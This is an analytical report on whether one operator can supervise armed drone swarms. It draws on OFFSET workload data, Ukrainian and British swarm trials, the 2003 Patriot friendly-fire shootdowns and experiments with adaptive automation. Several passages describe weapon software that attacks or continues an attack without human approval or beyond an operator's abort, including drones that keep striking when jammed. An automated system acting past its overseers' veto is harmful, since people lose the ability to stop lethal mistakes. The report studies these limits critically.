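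The two commanders shared that shift, dividing the town into east and west. The researchers measured only Commander 1's workload, which never reached overload. Commander 2, who started the mission plan, reported a higher workload than usual because of the talking and the need to coordinate near the boundary. The researchers suggest that sharing the work reduced Commander 1's load. Because the work was shared, the shift provides no evidence about the workload of a single commander.

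None of the other measured shifts used 100 physical vehicles. On 16 November, Commander 2 used 74 of the 91 available in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The shift's total reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and it counts every vehicle used during the shift, not the number active at once. Adams and colleagues treat physical and simulated vehicles alike because the commander gives them orders in the same way. However, simulated vehicles always carried out their tactics and never blocked one another, and blocked vehicles were one of the main causes of overload. Mixing the two types could also add work. Commander 1 once had to select only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area.

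The commanders helped develop the system, which matters more than the exact number of vehicles, since 90 would be nearly as impressive as 100. Adams and colleagues explain that the commander had to come from the team because of the swarm's size, the cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology. But on 17 November, the commander repaired the display and found the communication fault during the mission, which an ordinary user probably couldn't have done. However, much of that day's overload came from such repairs, and a finished product should need fewer of them.

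The commander was the only person operating the swarm but didn't make every decision alone. Another team member was responsible for deciding which plan and tactics to issue, down to instructions such as which building to inspect, and talking with that person added to the commander's workload. One commander found it especially demanding when a colleague switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

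Adams says in the interview that overload lasted three to five minutes at most, and that both commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue. The paper, however, reports that Commander 1 felt "red lined" when they had to keep choosing vehicles by hand. Commander 2 reported no such point but was physically tired near the end of shifts of more than three hours, and doubted they could stand for much longer. Adams also told Oregon State University that the workload estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but only for minutes at a time.

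A few minutes of overload may be harmless when drones are only looking for printed markers. But if each drone also sent confirmation requests that expired after 30 seconds, the four minutes and 15 seconds of overload on 17 November would span eight consecutive response windows. An average of 3 per cent is a poor guide to those minutes. Overload tended to occur when vehicles were failing or the commander was unsure what they were doing, which is when a supervisor is most likely to need to step in.

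In the interview, Adams calls the data a first step and says she isn't presenting "a final solution". Read that way, the claim holds up fairly well. The workload data also show that an expert can keep directing dozens of physical vehicles for hours and recover from short periods of heavy work.

### The work the commander didn't have to do

The researchers could not measure how accurately the commanders judged targets, because the printed markers already identified each target. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects would make more false identifications and might have to show the commander confidence levels. They expect that this could increase workload, but say the size of the effect is only a hypothesis until someone tests a particular system.

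Live video wouldn't be an easy remedy. The team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, the vehicles had no contact at all. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's workload.

A low workload wouldn't show that the judgements were good, either. A commander who approved every request without looking at the image would have very little to do. The score also wouldn't reliably identify a commander who looked carefully, because checking images is mostly visual work. With the equipment used at Fort Campbell, the visual part of the estimate would not have changed even if the commander had spent an hour examining thumbnails.

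## Reports from Ukraine and recent military trials

Unlike the OFFSET commanders, operators in Ukraine have to approve attacks on real people and vehicles, but nobody seems to have measured their workload or published their error rates. The public evidence comes from a few soldiers, the companies that sell the software, government announcements and the reporters who relay them. Neither soldiers nor manufacturers are neutral, but a soldier describing their own unit's missions is usually a better guide to practice than a manufacturer describing what its product could do.

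### Three drones and one trench

Most of the combat evidence concerns Swarmer's software, and much of it comes from one 2025 Wall Street Journal report. SAN, The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, and Kryzhanivska (2025) in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* all summarise that report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

According to The Decoder, the operator first marks the area to attack. A scout drone maps a route to the Russian position, and two drones with explosives follow. Once the system has identified a target, the operator authorises the attack. The drones then coordinate among themselves which one strikes and when. If one fails, another takes over its task.

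A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than 100 times in about a year, which is the best evidence of how often this happens. His unit usually flew three drones. Other units had flown up to eight, and tests had reached 25, but the summaries give these figures as group sizes, not drones per operator. Kryzhanivska adds that soldiers first used the system to lay mines, and later against Russian troops, equipment and infrastructure.

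A mission of this kind requires little judgement from the operator. Someone directing three drones against one trench has only one target to assess.

The crew is also larger than the ratio suggests. The officer said a standard mission has a planner, an operator and a navigator. That is three people instead of nine, but still one per drone.

Swarmer's own totals are much higher than the officer's. Its founder, Serhiy Kupriienko, told Defense One in September 2025 that soldiers had used the software in more than 70,000 operations. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), a later edition of the same newsletter, gives a reported total of more than 100,000 missions since April 2024. At the officer's rate, reaching 70,000 by September 2025 would have taken about 500 units, so the totals probably include many flights that were not group strikes.

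Danylo Tsvok, the director of Ukraine's Defence AI Centre A1, was more cautious, saying in May 2026 that drone swarms were "currently in the test phase", blue News reports. His account and the officer's can both be true, since a few units can use a system regularly while the army as a whole is still testing it.

In another system, Pasika, drones circle until ordered to strike. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Samosud told The Economist, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. His account supports the military value of having several drones ready at once, but it doesn't include how many he directed or how often he chose the wrong target.

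### Carrying twenty drones to the front

In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn*, Kupriienko says that one operator can potentially control 20 or more drones, but controls fewer in practice. Swarmer is only beginning to integrate its software with partners' systems at scale. Kupriienko considers physical preparation the main limit, because each drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it.

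Suppose two soldiers need five minutes to unpack, arm and check one drone. They can prepare three in 15 minutes, but twenty would take them an hour and 40 minutes, possibly under fire. Preparing twenty in 15 minutes would take seven pairs of soldiers. None of this work uses the operator's attention, and one group command can launch twenty drones as easily as three. Attack drones that explode on their targets don't come back, so the soldiers have to carry a new set forward for the next mission.

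Better launching equipment could remove much of this work, and then the operator's attention might become the limit. In the earlier queueing example, occasional confirmation requests from 16 drones took up all of the operator's time. A crew that prepares three drones for one known trench stays well below that workload.

Radio capacity also limits the group. SAN reports that in early missions the drones overloaded their networks by sending each other too much information. The problem grows quickly as drones are added under Kupriienko's definition of a swarm, in which every member knows everything about every other member. If each drone sent its status separately to each of the others, three drones would exchange six messages per update, eight would exchange 56, and 25 would exchange 600. Broadcasting one message to the whole group reduces the traffic, but the drones still have to share the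 channel. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because these networks are hard to scale.

In her 2026 article, Kryzhanivska repeats Kupriienko's statement that a swarm can include up to 690 drones. Her September 2025 newsletter gives 690 as the limit on simultaneous connections to the system, which the company could raise. The figure seems to be the number of drones the software can connect, not the size of a swarm that anyone has flown. According to the 2026 article, Swarmer's recent work involves groups of ten or more small attack drones.

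The company also claims that operators need little training. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that a school leaver can master the system in half an hour, while an experienced pilot takes a few hours because pilots ask more "what if?" questions. Half an hour may be enough to learn to give a group its task, but a supervisor who has to stop an attack needs the answers to the pilots' questions, such as what the other drones do when one loses its link.

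### What the operator has approved

Swarmer says that people authorise strikes. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that the final decision remains with the operator, and that "command gives permission to eliminate a specific target". The company's other chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that nobody can yet trust the technology to judge whether a target matters, according to blue News.

Kupriienko has also said that an operator can step in when a single drone has a problem, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible", in Kryzhanivska's summary. The two statements are compatible if the person decides before the attack and can't correct it afterwards.

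24 Канал's *Рои дронов* (in Russian) contains a longer version of the argument. In it, Kupriienko says that one operator can't rescue the situation with 20 drones because nobody can physically keep control of them all. The software therefore needs a prepared response to each failure, such as a munition that doesn't work, a lost link or lost navigation. He was explaining an engineering problem, so by "impossible" he probably meant that a person can't save each drone in difficulty, not that the system lacks a stop command. Still, an operator who can't keep track of 20 drones may not notice that one is heading for the wrong truck, and so wouldn't know to use the stop command.

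Approval can also come much earlier than the assurance suggests. Kupriienko described to Kryzhanivska a task for ten drones, which is to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment somewhere in a designated area. He compared the area to a "kill box", a military term for a zone in which forces may attack targets under conditions set beforehand. The person who assigns the task is responsible for making sure that there are no civilians in the area, as with rocket artillery. In such a mission, the person accepts the risk before any drone has found a tank, so there is no image of that tank to judge. (Whether this counts as human control is partly a legal question.)

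The Decoder's account of the combat missions describes stricter control, in which the operator marks an area and then authorises the attack after the system has identified a target. But Kupriienko also told Euromaidan Press that the system can change the target automatically. He doesn't explain whether a change after authorisation needs the operator's approval or whether the system attacks the new target without it.

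Marc Lange, a strategic adviser quoted by Kryzhanivska, suspects that companies are playing down their drones' independence. In a LinkedIn post, he argues that a person in the loop is too slow for the final approach of an attack, and that Ukrainian systems have long been able to complete it alone, although their makers don't advertise this. Even if he is right, Swarmer's assurance could be true, because a drone could complete the final approach by itself after a person had chosen the target.

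Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a disputed ten-drone attack near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, that reportedly had no human approval.

### Whether an abort can reach the drones

The public accounts of Swarmer don't establish what the operator sees between approval and impact, which could be live video, icons on a map or nothing useful. Kupriienko told Defense One that the drones can provide visual confirmation of the damage, but this comes after the strike and can help only with the next decision.

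He told 24 Канал that if an enemy jams the connection to the ground or to a remote operator, the drones can keep working within their group, because the links between them are much harder to jam. Swarmer designed the system assuming that it might lose up to 90 per cent of data packets and that individual drones would keep dropping out of the network. A drone that loses every link stops synchronising with the others and no longer carries out its last task.

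Suppose the operator approves an attack on a truck, then sees a family walk up to it and sends an abort. The order may get through if the ground link works, but if jamming has cut off the whole group from the ground, the drones can continue the attack without receiving it. According to Kupriienko's description, a drone that has lost contact with both the ground and its group should drop the attack. The links between drones that keep a group working through jamming can therefore also let an attack continue after the operator can no longer veto it.

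One drone with a working ground link might be able to relay the abort to the rest, although Kupriienko doesn't describe this. He also doesn't say how long a drone waits before treating its link as lost, or whether the rule applies once it is diving. A drone that takes ten seconds to detect the loss could finish a five-second dive first. Swarmer's limit of one operator transmission a minute could delay an abort even without jamming, if it applied during an attack.

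Pasika's operator can prevent an attack simply by not ordering one while the drones circle, but after the order faces the same problem.

### Several interceptors, several targets

Ukrainian companies are also trying to let one operator direct several interceptors, the small drones that destroy Russian attack drones in flight. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* relays a Business Insider report on the work, which is coordinated by the government-backed technology group Brave1. Some developers are working on central control of several drones, which is closer to use, and others on letting the drones coordinate among themselves. Brave1 eventually wants fully autonomous interception that still keeps people in the loop for "target control", which could mean approving each target or only being able to override the software.

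RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) likewise reports that developers expect one pilot to be able to control several interceptors, nearby or at a distance. It also quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief saying that interceptors have destroyed more than 2,300 targets. That figure covers interceptors already in service, so it isn't evidence that one person can direct several at once.

Operators could need more judgement for interceptors than for Swarmer's strikes on trenches. Brave1 wants one interceptor to destroy one Shahed reliably, so an operator with five interceptors could be responsible for five separate targets. Operators also have less time once an interceptor nears its target. Four Ukrainian models have top speeds of about 300 to 450 kilometres an hour, according to Kyiv Post, so they can cover a kilometre in 8 to 12 seconds. Tracking the incoming drones early could let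 operators approve targets sooner. An attack drone has nobody on board, so the main risk of a wrong approval is destroying a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft.

### The British trial and others

The recent trial that most clearly included human approval took place near Usk in Wales. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) and УНІАН's *Перша країна світу випробувала повністю автономний рій дронів* (in Ukrainian) relay The Telegraph's report on it. Eight quadcopters took off by themselves. Two flew ahead to search a valley containing mock-ups of a tank and armoured personnel carriers, while engineers watched on screens in a command truck. After these scouts found the vehicles, an operator confirmed the attack. One drone then carried out a simulated strike while the others continued to scout.

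The drones waited for a person's permission, which makes the strike an example of management by consent, although УНІАН called the swarm "fully autonomous" in its headline. The developers had made more than 200 real test flights and hundreds of simulated ones. Neither account mentions civilian vehicles in the valley or an attempt to cancel an attack after approval. The trial therefore shows that the approval step works technically, but not how well the operator would use it with a less obvious target. The reports also don't give the number of people running the system, so a ratio of eight drones to one operator would be a guess.

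Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in September 2026 that the army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones. The army tested two designs, one from BlueBear and one from a consortium led by Applied Intuition, the company behind the trial in Wales. Dstl emphasises reconnaissance and plans more trials in 2026 and 2027. It calls the experiments successful, but its announcement contains no error rates, workload figures or number of drones per operator.

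Mediafax's *Noul război* (in Romanian) reports two other trials. In June, British, American and Australian personnel launched up to six drones at a time on Salisbury Plain to search areas and send images to a user. In September, the American company Lockheed Martin tested defensive drones that adjusted their formation to block an opposing swarm. The company says the formation held even when some drones temporarily lost their connection. This is useful in defending against a swarm, but it doesn't prove that an operator can still stop the formation when links are lost.

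In January 2026, the Pentagon released a video from the Swarm Forge programme showing several small attack drones hitting targets in quick succession. The Straits Times reports that the operator only selects a target and Auterion's software carries out the rest of the attack. If one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The video is good evidence that the strikes happened, but because it is government promotional material, it can't be relied on to show how often such strikes fail.

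Russian claims come mainly from the state and its companies. *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, reports that the state corporation Rostec has tested software that lets one operator control up to ten drones. The first drone to detect a target shares it with the others, which then strike simultaneously. The developers say that an onboard neural network can also set the order of attack and choose a drone to assess the damage without operator input. The article doesn't mention a person approving the target.

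Russia's V2U drones coordinate in a simpler way, according to The Straits Times. Each has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in the order of attack, and a drone that sees the one before it miss takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one before it may attack before its turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. If V2U drones have no link to an operator, as the Ukrainian analysis discussed earlier suggests, nobody could correct such a mistake in flight.

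Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to track down groups firing rockets, but The Straits Times notes that it is unclear how the drones communicated. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics later claimed to have demonstrated one operator controlling several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. SAN lists China among the countries developing swarms but does not describe a trial.

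Large attacks can make one-person control look more advanced than it is. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analyst's blog post, points out that a hundred drones flying preplanned routes are a salvo, not a swarm. There is no public evidence that Russia's Shaheds redistribute targets among themselves in flight. Ukraine used 117 drones to attack Russian air bases in June 2025, but they didn't coordinate as a group. According to the post, neither side has reached true swarm warfare at scale.

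The table includes only ratios that a named source gives, since most of the trials report a group size without the number of operators.

| System or unit | Drones per operator | Who gives the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer's scout and two bombers | 3 | The Straits Times; the officer gives the same usual group size | Used in combat |
| Lasar's Group | 5 | Mukhina, a reporter | A combat unit, but routine use is unconfirmed |
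| Rostec's Supercam drones | Up to 10 | Developers, through Sputnik International | Tested, according to state media |
| Swarmer's potential | 20 or more | Its founder, in Euromaidan Press | Above current practice, by his own account |

### The missing records

There seems to be no public log of how many confirmation requests these operators received, or how many they approved, refused or left unanswered. There are also no published counts of aborts sent, aborts that arrived in time or strikes on the wrong target. Without these figures, more than 100 uses by one unit can show that the system was useful enough to keep using, but not how well anyone supervised it.

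A count of approvals would be hard to interpret on its own. If operators approved 99 requests out of 100, the planners might have chosen clear targets, or the operators might have stopped checking. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the images the operators saw and independent evidence of what was there. To assess aborts, the investigator would also need to know when each abort order reached the drone.

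Armies have good reason to keep such records secret, since an enemy could use them to learn how long operators take to decide and when jamming works. Small Wars Journal warns that drones working with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video after an attack, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Kupriienko told NV Business, in an interview Kryzhanivska cites, that Swarmer's testing aims to make every error traceable to its cause. The company may therefore have records of some of its system's errors, but outsiders can't use them to check its assurances about human control.

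## Accidents with air-defence weapons under human supervision

Outsiders can't check what Ukraine's swarm operators saw before each strike, but official inquiries have reconstructed what operators of an older weapon, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, saw before fatal accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system's software classified objects on radar and handled much of each engagement while soldiers supervised.

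### How the automatic mode came into use

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator approves (management by consent), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators can also abort a missile in flight.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley argues that the apparent success made the Army complacent.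 His main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait was beginning its descent from about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and the Patriot missile killed both of the Tornado's airmen.

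The crew had little information besides the symbol. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. It therefore lacked the wider picture of air traffic, which the inquiry thought would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The inquiry puts the time the crew had to decide at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two may be counting from different moments, such as the first radar contact and the software's classification, but neither explains how it arrived at its figure. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft, since the flight path was changing. The crew might have been able to wait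 if it had a minute, but probably not if it had less than ten seconds.

It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. The British summary states only that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley treats both accidents as results of automatic operation. The soldiers accepted the software's label, whether they ordered the launch or let the software proceed.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone returned a launcher to ready.

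On 2 April, the software reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight and, with no missile to find, picked up a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. Hawley doesn't say how many seconds the director had, but describes the deadlines for ballistic missiles as very short.

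Hawley attributes the false missile to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars positioned close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. Postol proposes a similar mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar calculates distance from how long its pulse takes to return, so if it mistakes the echo of a neighbour's pulse for its own, it can show an object where there is none.

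Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the military concluded operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook a U.S. Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. If the same interference corrupted the tracks they were all looking at, the extra people didn't provide an independent check.

An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The second look had depended on the director remembering that "ready" meant "fire". Hawley argues that the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

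### Five kinds of fault

The two accidents involved different classification faults. The radar was tracking a real object in the Tornado's case, but the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a track for a missile that did not exist, and narrower criteria might not have removed that track.

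The identification equipment failed mainly in the Tornado. Ground crew had tested its encrypted transponder before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The inquiry's best explanation was a power failure that the cockpit warnings didn't show. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode, which the inquiry counted as a contributory factor, though the codes wouldn't have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation also blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence.

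Poor communications isolated the battery that shot down the Tornado, and the problem was wider than that battery's missing radios. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that American air-defence systems couldn't reliably share radar tracks or match those that belonged to the same object. In the F/A-18's case, the order got through, but the director who gave it wasn't thinking about the batteries' mode.

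The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on false alarms. Hawley adds that earlier tests had revealed the software's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but operator training didn't cover the problem.

Procedures also contributed. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners hadn't taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account. A procedure existed for aircraft with failed transponders, but it could help only a crew that knew its transponder had failed.

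The broad criteria would have done no harm if the transponder had replied, and its silence would have mattered less with narrower criteria. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) examines the Tornado accident for unsafe interactions between parts rather than for a single failed part or person to blame.

### How monitoring erodes the skill to intervene

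In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are bad at this kind of work, and that some of the damage happens long before an emergency.

While the software works properly, the operator has little to do and attention drifts. When something unusual happens, the operator notices late and must work out what is going on before deciding whether to intervene. Over months, the operator also loses skills that require hands-on practice, as pilots do when they rely too much on automatic flight controls. The software fails mostly in unusual situations, so the operator gets the least practice with the cases where a person is needed most. Simulators help, but Hawley points out that extreme situations are hard to train for.

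An automated system can require more expertise than a manual one, because the operator has to understand both the air battle and how the software produces its results. The Army nevertheless reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He says officials were satisfied that humans were in control even if this meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

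Hawley's team based its account on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training, and didn't measure how crews' skills changed over time. Hindsight is less of a concern than usual because Hawley says he made the argument in a 1992 paper, although a version came out only after the accidents, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). The accidents are better evidence that crews never acquired skills than that they lost them. The Army's board criticised training built on "rote drills", which better initial training could correct, whereas skills that fade through disuse need regular practice for as long as someone does the job.

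In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software and a larger command post, and mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still too common. The crews had been poorly prepared for the test, so it's unclear how much of the problem was due to training and how much to the equipment.

*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, since they would still have had little time or information with which to overrule the software. That objection is fair if they had to recognise the Tornado, but according to the British inquiry they only had to wait. Waiting would have required a crew trained to suspect false alarms and willing to risk their lives if the missile was real.

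### Would better identification or more automation have saved them?

The Tornado accident makes a strong case for better identification, because the inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Afterwards, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every type of transponder failure. A better transponder would probably have helped the F/A-18 less, because the system had reported a missile that didn't exist, and the aircraft's transponder couldn't have replied for it.

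Better software might also have given crews fewer false alarms. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, an assumed rate, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. At one error in 100,000 sorties, the expected number of false alarms would have fallen below one, without requiring crews to make better decisions in under a minute. Software could also have compared tracks from neighbouring radars to find ghosts, or warned the director that "ready" would launch a missile.

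Holding fire is also dangerous, because a missile that gets through can kill. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* traces the failure to a timing error that built up when the computer ran for too long without a restart. In 2003, none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who insist on approving everything could be overwhelmed. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force required its specific permission for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriots out of the war, and that it was lucky there were no more missiles to stop.

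The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended more operator control, because the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The two positions are compatible if crews can adjust the level of automation to the threat, but crews must then know which mode the system is in, as the F/A-18 accident showed.

### What carries over to drones

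A swarm operator would have about as much time to respond as the Patriot crew did, since the 30 seconds in the queueing example falls between the two estimates for the Tornado. Both also depend on a label from software. A drone operator with a good thumbnail is better off than the crew, which had only a symbol, but one who receives just the word "truck" is in much the same position.

An operator commanding a group of drones could make a mistake much like the "ready" order. If twenty drones are holding and some already have targets, an order to resume could restart the search or release several attacks, depending on a setting the operator may have forgotten. Drones that select their target again during the final approach could also attack a different object from the one the operator approved, much as the missile's seeker found the F/A-18.

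Labels can also end up on the wrong object before approval. *Machine Failing* describes one reconstruction of the 1988 accident in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computer gave the airliner a new track number, then assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received the wrong aircraft's details, which would explain why they thought the airliner was descending. Drones that pass targets to one another could create the same confusion if they number them inconsistently.

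The Patriot's soldiers shot down the Tornado, killing its crew, because they believed a missile was about to hit them. A drone operator who holds fire on a parked truck usually loses only a target, so waiting is a more realistic safeguard. Operators of interceptor drones face a situation closer to the Patriot's, because an attack drone they fail to stop may kill someone.

Patriot crews also had more people, whereas a lone drone operator has nobody to disagree with. One crew member identified targets and decided whether to engage, and another fired and helped with the tracks, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). But nothing in the inquiries suggests that either crew had a queue of requests. The crews had too little to do until the last minute, so keeping a drone operator's workload low wouldn't by itself prevent similar accidents.

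Even when the link works, a person must also decide in time to stop an attack. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a Houthi cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Someone called over a voice circuit to stop shooting. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

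Operators also have to identify trucks differently from radar tracks. Friendly aircraft carry transponders, so a better transponder system can prevent some friendly-fire deaths. An army could fit something similar to its own trucks, but neither a farmer's truck nor an enemy's would send a signal, and the operator would still have to use the image to tell them apart.

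## Tests of ways to help the operator keep up

When several drones reach a convoy together, their supervisor's workload can jump as suddenly as a Patriot crew's. Researchers have tried adding software that takes over some of the work, software that shows the operator where to look, and a second operator. Most of their tests measured how well people handled several tasks or robots at once, not whether they could tell a military truck from a farmer's.

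### Automation that responds to workload

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when the operator seems overloaded and hands them back when the operator has too little to do. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) tested it on 18 people, with a workload estimate much like the one later used at OFFSET. Participants walked between screens to keep a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick, reset warning lights, balance fuel tanks and answer radio messages. If three estimates in a row showed overload, or a model predicted poor performance in the next minute, the software took over every task the person wasn't working on. It could also let people answer the radio by voice instead of with a mouse.

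In the busiest periods, people without help reset 60 per cent of the lights and gauges in time. They reset 85 per cent when tasks were automated, and 76 per cent when they had voice control and better-timed alarms. But people with both kinds of help kept their fuel tanks in range only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for people without help. Only eight people used any of the adaptive versions, so these differences could be due to chance.

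The software needed three estimates, five seconds apart, each based on 30 seconds of sensor readings. That may be too slow for drones, because a burst of confirmation requests with 30-second deadlines could expire before the software reacted. Reacting faster has a drawback too. Heard and colleagues warn that frequent switching can add to workload as people keep checking which tasks are theirs.

Software can also track the operator's mistakes instead of heartbeats. In the main experiment in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 people supervised one simulated aircraft and one ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found, and also had to notice when icons moved on a map. Halfway through, the software checked how many of four icon changes they had noticed,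 and took over identifying targets if they had noticed fewer than half. In another version, it took over at the same point regardless of score.

| | No automation | Automation for everyone | Automation for people below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The help clearly made a difference, but the advantage of adapting it to the person is puzzling. Parasuraman and colleagues report that the threshold triggered the automation in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. Nearly everyone therefore got the same help at the same time in both versions, so adaptation can hardly explain why the adaptive version did better.

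The software took over identification, the task a drone supervisor is supposed to keep. People had to monitor its identifications, but the main results don't show whether they would have caught a wrong one. If an armed drone's software took over target identification whenever the operator was busy, the workload score would improve because the operator had stopped judging targets.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied whether software should take over a task or only suggest doing so. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks on one screen, with automation that could do most of them about 80 per cent as well as possible. In one version, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the other, the software moved tasks between the aviator and the automation without asking. The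 aviators understood the situation better when they made the decision. A panel explaining the software's reasons increased their workload, so Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when needed.

But an offer still gives the supervisor one more thing to answer. A supervisor with three trucks waiting may not notice it, so the software also needs a default for unanswered offers.

### Telling the operator which robot to deal with next

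Another approach leaves the work with operators but helps them prioritize it. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) returned to the maze game, in which people with eight robots often sent too many into the building and couldn't get them out in time. The researchers used a simulation to find the best order of priorities for each minute of the game. One recommendation was not to send robots in during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted that people who followed the advice would score nearly three points more.

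Twelve people then played with eight robots in three ways. They chose robots without recommendations, chose with the recommended ones highlighted in orange, or pressed "Next" to let the software choose. Scores did not differ significantly between the three ways, though the average was lowest when the software chose.

One reason was that people took 1.6 seconds longer over each robot they hadn't chosen, because they had to work out what it was doing. In the busy queue of the earlier 11-drone example, adding 1.6 seconds to each 15-second judgement raises the mean time to an answer from 48 to 69 seconds and the share of late answers from 54 to 65 per cent.

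The prediction also failed because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time people needed to find a city on the map from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues had to correct the model for this before comparing it with the results. An army's priority software could go wrong just as easily after a change of camera or terrain.

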